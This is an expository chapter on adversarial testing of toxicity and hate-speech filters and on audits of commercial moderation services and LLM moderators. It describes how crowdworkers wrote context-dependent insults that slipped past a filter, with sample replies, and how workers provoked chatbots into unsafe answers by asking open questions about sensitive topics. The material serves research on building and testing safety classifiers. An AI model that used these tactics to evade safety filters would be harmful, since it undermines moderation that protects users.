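After the third round, Dinan and colleagues gave the workers a fragment of a friendly conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply that the filter would let through. When one speaker mentioned working at a gas station, the worker replied, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station". When another said they loved to read, the reply was "reading the menu doesnt count". Neither reply would seem offensive without the line before it.

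The workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, although they faced the most thoroughly retrained filter so far. Their messages also became shorter, averaging 37 characters, down from 46 in the third round, because part of the meaning already came from the conversation.

The rise may have been larger than the score suggests. If a share p of messages gets through and a worker has two independent attempts at each of five points, the expected score is:

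score = 5 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

For the first three rounds, the formula gives 4.7, 2.6 and 1.7, close to the reported scores. For the dialogue round, in which 76.8 per cent of messages got past the filter, it gives 4.7, but the reported score is 2.89. Dinan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but both figures are well above those for the third round.

Because the filter had never learned to use conversational context, these breaks are weak evidence that it relied on single words. The researchers therefore trained new classifiers on the replies, with and without the preceding conversation, and averaged the F1 score for offensive replies over five training runs.

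| Classifier | Reply only | Reply and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT, with everything as one text | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, with the reply marked off from the conversation | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Including the earlier conversation made fastText perform worse, probably because it averages word vectors, and a few offensive words in the reply change the average less when they follow a long friendly exchange. BERT did better with the conversation, especially when its input marked where the reply began. The gas-station reply is offensive because it belittles what the other person has just said, so a classifier needs to compare the reply with the conversation.

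BERT reached 59.0 even without the conversation. Many of the replies must have been classifiable on their own, either from their content or because the harmless replies again came from ConvAI2 and had a different style. The 7.4-point gain from context is thus an average over all replies, including those that did not need it.

### Attacking the chatbot instead of the filter

A filter trained only on people's messages may miss a chatbot's offensive answer to an innocent question. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), two members of the 2019 team and four other researchers therefore collected 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot say something unsafe. Workers often began with profanity, which existing filters caught. When new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, the bots gave more unsafe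 replies and the workers' own messages became less offensive.

The researchers also retested the 2019 data with newer classifiers, pretrained on Reddit conversations. The table gives F1 for unsafe messages.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | 2019 adversarial messages | New chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 filter for single messages | 78.0 | 67.6 | not given |
| 2019 filter for dialogues | 81.2 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
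| Newer classifier, trained on the 2019 data | 85.0 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Larger newer classifier, with chatbot conversations added | 83.3 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

Better pretraining raised the score on the 2019 adversarial messages by almost 13 points. It also raised the score on Wikipedia comments above that of the original 2019 filter, so training on adversarial messages does not always lower the Wikipedia score. Xu and colleagues give no precision figures, so it is unclear whether the false alarms also went away.

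The newer classifier still performed poorly on the new attacks, with an F1 of 61.0 on the chatbot conversations. A larger version did no better until the researchers trained it on conversations of that kind. When they cut each training example down to its last message, the larger classifier still scored 78.3, only 2.5 points lower than with the preceding conversation included. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the kind of messages that people and bots write in such exchanges.

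Xu and colleagues then used the classifiers to screen a chatbot's replies, changing the subject whenever a classifier flagged something. On a set of deliberately provocative conversations, people judged 55 per cent of the unscreened replies acceptable. The figure rose to 78.2 per cent with the 2019 filter, 87.2 per cent with the newer classifier, and 94.4 per cent after training on the chatbot conversations. By this measure, the 2019 filter still removed about half of the unacceptable replies, even though it had not been trained on this kind of attack.

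### More rounds and more expensive annotators

Vidgen and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 41,255 texts written by 20 trained annotators who earned £16 an hour. The annotators' texts fooled the starting classifier 54.7 per cent of the time, even though its training data combined 11 existing collections. Over the next three rounds, the rate fell to 34.3, 27.8 and 27.7 per cent. Retraining may still have been helping in the last round, because the annotators were becoming more skilled and drew on real hate sites for difficult material. Implicit abuse fooled the classifiers 46.4 per cent of the time, and threats did so 18.2 per cent of the time.

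The project also revealed problems that could have affected the 2019 experiment. Some annotators reused a template and changed only the group it named, until the researchers banned this. The classifier's scores also dropped substantially when the test included texts by annotators whose work was not in the training data, apparently because it had learned some individual habits of the annotators it was trained on. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators who were not in the training data. Dinan and colleagues do not mention taking this precaution.

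Accuracy on HateCheck as a whole rose from 60 to 95 per cent, above Perspective's 77. The researchers note that this test was not fully independent, because in the second round they had given annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, many of which HateCheck also tests.

Three or four rounds may also be too few to judge the method. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, using ten short passages. Training on ordinary examples gave better results for the first four rounds, but by the end the classifier trained on adversarial examples made 26 per cent fewer errors on a test that experts had written without trying to fool any program. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect. The advantage did not extend to existing inference tests with other passages, on which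 the two classifiers did about equally well.

### How long the gains last

No published test shows how the 2019 filter would do on recent messages, but Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested the classifiers of Vidgen and colleagues on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The posts came from a collection of online attacks in Singapore. They averaged the F1 for hateful and harmless posts over the six years, on a scale of 0 to 100.

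| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Vidgen, round 1 | 59.8 |
| Vidgen, round 2 | 55.3 |
| Vidgen, round 3 | 56.4 |
| Vidgen, round 4 | 59.2 |
| Perspective | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.8 |

The later rounds brought no improvement on the Reddit posts. Perspective did better than the final classifier on these posts, though it had done much worse on HateCheck. Across all the models in the study, a high rank on HateCheck did not predict a high rank on the Reddit posts (correlation −0.27, 90 per cent confidence interval −0.59 to 0.13).

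The fourth-round classifier's F1 for hateful posts fell from 50.6 on posts from 2017 to 36.5 on those from 2022. Changing language may be one reason. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a political insult in Britain, and suggest that classifiers rely too heavily on older associations between words and meanings. But most of the decline came before 2020, when Vidgen's annotators started work, so aging training data cannot be the only cause. The posts also come from a different source than the training data and were not written to fool a classifier. The result is better evidence that the gains did not carry over to ordinary posts than that they faded over time.

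A second test in the same study isolated the effect of new vocabulary more closely. It used 341 pairs of sentences in which a recently coined word replaced an older one without changing the meaning. The first-round classifier changed its label in 3.5 per cent of the pairs and the fourth-round one in 6.5 per cent, a difference of about ten pairs. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4 per cent, although it was more accurate overall than any of the four classifiers.

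Other research also suggests filters lose accuracy as language changes. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, reports that studies consistently find that hate speech classifiers' accuracy drops sharply on texts written long before or after their training data.

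## Commercial moderation filters and the closure of Perspective, 2025 and 2026

Websites that rent a moderation filter from a large company cannot retrain it as language changes, unlike researchers who build their own, and they seldom know what it was trained on. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five such services by sending them more than five million queries and studying the scores. The services were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. The results describe the services as they were from March to August 2024, when the queries ran.

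### Errors on open and implicit hate

The researchers used four collections of labelled texts. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain contains short posts. Hate in both is mostly explicit. The other two, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or metaphor instead of slurs. One ToxiGen sentence ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. People wrote the SBIC texts, while a language model wrote many of those in ToxiGen.

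Each cell below gives the percentage of hateful texts that the service missed, followed by the percentage of harmless texts that it flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 | 25 / 13 | 52 / 7 |
| Perspective | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 | 55 / 22 | 75 / 1 |
| OpenAI | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 | 53 / 9 | 54 / 6 |
| Microsoft | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 | 42 / 32 | 64 / 16 |
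| Google | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 | 22 / 50 | 36 / 39 |

The miss rate of about 54 per cent for OpenAI on ToxiGen corrects the published figure of 33.2 per cent. Half the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the published accuracy of 70.3 per cent implies the higher rate.

All five services missed a larger share of the hateful texts in each implicit collection than in either explicit one. Google's service missed the fewest, but only because it flagged so many texts. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

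Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts and flagged hardly any of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 83, meaning that it scored a hateful text above a harmless one 83 per cent of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts with a moderate increase in false positives. Lowering the threshold would have helped less on SBIC, where the AUC was only 74 and Perspective already flagged 22 per cent of the harmless texts.

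The labels add further uncertainty. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the misses from HateXplain and ToxiGen. They judged 7 to 12 per cent of the sample, depending on the service, not to be hateful, and were unsure about another 12 to 18 per cent.

### The names of groups as cues

Implicit hate often contains no word that a filter has learned to associate with abuse. Filters also learn to associate the names of groups with abuse, and many harmless sentences contain those names. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) described this problem in Jigsaw's classifiers. Early versions trained on Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

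The cause was in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. If 9.6 per cent of the comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, the word appeared in about 0.23 per cent of the harmless ones. The naive Bayes formula from the previous chapter then gives it this weight:

ln(3 / 0.23) ≈ 2.5

"Idiot" has the same weight in the toy filter, so the filter would score "I am a gay man" at 0.88, the same as "you are an idiot". The weight of "gay" accurately reflects the data, in which more than half the comments containing the word were toxic. But the word was common in abuse because abusers used it, not because it is itself abusive, just as "horror" was common in unfavourable film reviews without being a criticism.

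Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". On these sentences, the AUC rose from 95.2 to 96.0, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 94.6. On ordinary comments, the AUC stayed almost the same. The gain was small, and the repair covered only words on the researchers' list of 51.

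The 2025 audit used some of the same templates to check whether commercial services still had the problem. Hartmann and colleagues took 34 neutral words for marginalised groups and replaced each with a word for the corresponding majority, leaving the rest of the sentence alone. This gave 25,738 pairs from the templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. For each pair, they calculated:

difference = score with the majority word − score with the minority word

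A negative result means the minority word raised the score. The mean was −0.24 for "gay", enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above 0.5, and −0.05 for the wider LGBTQ+ category. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's reacted least overall. Words for Latino people usually lowered the score slightly, which fits the services' tendency to miss hate against them.

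Only the group's name changes in these pairs, so nothing else in the sentence can explain the difference. The effect was smaller in hateful sentences, where other words had already put the score near its maximum. The averages do not show how many sentences crossed a threshold, but a mean difference of 0.05 would seldom change a label.

### Which words caused the mistakes

To find which words contributed to particular errors, Hartmann and colleagues hid different combinations of words in the misclassified texts and recorded how the score changed. They used these changes to estimate each word's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score across all possible orders of revealing the words.

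Suppose a service scores a text at 0.1 when both "gay" and "pride" are hidden, 0.5 when only "gay" is visible, 0.1 when only "pride" is visible, and 0.4 when both are. "Gay" adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.3 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.35. "Pride" adds 0 if it is revealed first and −0.1 if it is revealed second, so its value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.3, the total rise in the score when both words are revealed.

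The words with high values in the false alarms included "gay", "jews", "muslim" and "hindu". In the misses, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score, much as common words did in Gröndahl and colleagues' padding experiment.

The researchers then sorted 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by likely cause. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the five services.

| Cause | Share of the service's errors (%) |
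|---|---|
| **False alarms** | |
| Neutral sentence that names a group | 6 (Perspective) to 27 (Microsoft) |
| Descriptive statement | 9 (Microsoft) to 35 (Google) |
| Counter-speech, which argues against hate | 6 (OpenAI) to 9 (three services) |
| Reclaimed slur | 0 (Google, Perspective) to 10 (OpenAI) |
| Other false alarms on slurs | 5 (Google) to 23 (Perspective) |
| Negation | 0 (three services) to 5 (Perspective) |
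| **Misses** | |
| Implicit hate | 19 (OpenAI) to 28 (Microsoft) |
| Group named indirectly | 8 (Google, Perspective) to 15 (Amazon) |
| Positive word | 4 (Amazon) to 9 (Google) |
| Negation | 2 (Google, Perspective) to 4 (three services) |
| Altered spelling | 0 (Amazon, Google) to 3 (Microsoft) |

All these figures are shares of the errors, not error rates. Negation and altered spelling may rank low because the two collections contain few denied or misspelled insults, so the table does not show that the services had fixed the problems of 2017. The researchers also consulted the word values when they chose a cause for each error, so their sorting is not independent evidence that the words were to blame, and the swapped pairs are more convincing evidence of this.

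### One filter at both ends of training

Errors like these affect more than online comments, because developers also used Perspective to build and test language models. For *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) searched three databases and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparing toxicity and hate speech classifiers | 83 |
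| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online debate | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Some developers used Perspective to score text collected to train a language model, and discarded what it flagged. After training, they or others used Perspective to count the model's toxic replies. The filter's errors can therefore affect both the choice of training data and the toxicity count.

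Suppose a developer filters a dataset of 1,000 friendly texts that contain a group's reclaimed slurs and 1,000 politely hostile texts about that group. If the filter wrongly removes 60 per cent of the friendly texts and catches only 10 per cent of the hostile ones, 400 friendly and 900 hostile texts remain. The hostile share rises from 50 to 69 per cent, so a model trained on the filtered data would learn about the group mostly from people who dislike it.

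The developer then uses the same filter to compare two finished models on 100 replies each. The first model writes ten politely hostile replies, and the filter flags one. The second writes ten friendly replies with reclaimed slurs, and the filter flags six. The measured toxicity rates are 1 and 6 per cent, so the developer picks the hostile model. Human readers, or a filter with different faults, could have exposed the mistake.

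A real case, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences taken from web pages and used to test language models. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to choose the sentences, and developers then use Perspective to score what a model writes in response. A good result shows that the model avoided what Perspective scores as toxic, which is not quite the same as what people find toxic.

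Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on the published uses of Perspective and its known errors, and leave measuring the damage caused by this circularity to later work. They also warn that the long list of criticisms does not prove Perspective was worse than its competitors, since Jigsaw published far more about its classifier than other companies did about theirs.

### Retraining without notice

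Jigsaw also retrained Perspective sometimes, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset with equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity scores. Its creators cut each sentence in two so that a language model could continue the first half and Perspective could score the continuation.

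When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 that had been rated toxic in 2020 no longer were, and 232 were newly rated toxic. They report a net fall of 49 per cent in the number of toxic prompts, but their table shows a fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46 per cent.

The fall may have been an improvement. The rescoring compared two versions of Perspective only with each other, so it cannot show which was closer to human judgement. Either way, researchers could no longer compare a new model's score with one from an earlier paper.

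This affected HELM, a public ranking of language models, within about six months of its launch. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored replies of its 37 models. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 of them, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its replies had not changed. The researchers recommended keeping a fixed set of control texts and rescoring it whenever a model was added to the ranking. If the control scores changed, the older results would need rescoring.

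### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Perspective was still working on 28 August 2026, when Hartmann and colleagues finished scoring texts for an archive.

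The archive holds Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, including HateCheck and RealToxicityPrompts. After the closure, researchers will be able to look up those scores but not submit new sentences, so they could not, for example, add "not" to an archived insult and see how its score changes. The archive covers only the 2026 version of Perspective, so researchers cannot use it to recover the scores behind older papers. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and the instructions it gave to raters.

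### Language models as moderators

Many sites are replacing filters like Perspective with language models. A developer can write a policy in ordinary English and ask a general-purpose model whether a post breaks it. Other developers use guard models, which are language models trained specifically for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

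A language model has learned from far more text than the older filters, so it should recognise more indirect attacks. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian posts, offers some support for this. Implicit hate made up 7 per cent of the hateful posts, but 31 per cent of those that a fine-tuned Llama 3 missed and 22 per cent of those that GPT-5 missed. If the test posts had the same mix as the whole collection, one can work out how much more often each model missed implicit hate than open hate:

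Llama 3: (0.31 / 0.07) / (0.69 / 0.93) ≈ 6.0

GPT-5: (0.22 / 0.07) / (0.78 / 0.93) ≈ 3.7

Llama 3 was thus about six times as likely to miss implicit hate as open hate, and GPT-5 was nearly four times as likely. These ratios do not give either model's miss rate. Among the kinds of implicit hate, Llama 3 had the most trouble with cultural and historical references, followed by sarcasm and figurative language, which were counted as one category.

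GPT-5 also flagged neutral metaphors as hateful, so its advantage may come partly from flagging figurative language more readily. *Cracking the Code* (2025) found a similar trade-off when researchers told language models about the types of coded language used in implicit hate. Naming the types or giving examples worked better than combining names, examples and explanations. Given all three, the models more often mistook neutral statements about groups for hate.

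*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) suggests that a model must look up facts to recognize some implicit hate, while other examples require it to infer what the writer is implying. Looking up facts for the second kind can add irrelevant material that hides the sarcasm. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o also often misread hateful metaphors.

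Reclaimed slurs test the opposite error. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave 300 posts containing slurs to four general-purpose models, three guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59 per cent were reclaimed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

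kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The systems' kappas over all the posts ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for a slur against women and lowest for one against Black people, for which nearly every kappa was below zero. WildGuard flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed sense.

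Some of this disagreement comes from missing information. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Perspective received only the post. WildGuard's developers also designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. But although Llama Guard 3's written policy defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people, the model assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to largely the same categories, as one would expect if the slur determined the classification.

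A clearer policy raised some systems' scores. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the score of about 0.74 it would have got by calling every post reclaimed. The instruction lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that it did not help ShieldGemma tell the two apart and that it raised the risk of missing real abuse. Giving Llama 3 definitions made it less accurate.

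The definitions affected the models' explanations more consistently. Words from the definition of reclaimed use became prominent even in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. A model's explanation can therefore sound like careful interpretation even if the model has not interpreted the post any better.

The general-purpose models in this audit date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Every post contained a slur, so the results do not show how guard models handle sarcasm without slurs, or whether they still flag a sentence such as "you are not an idiot".
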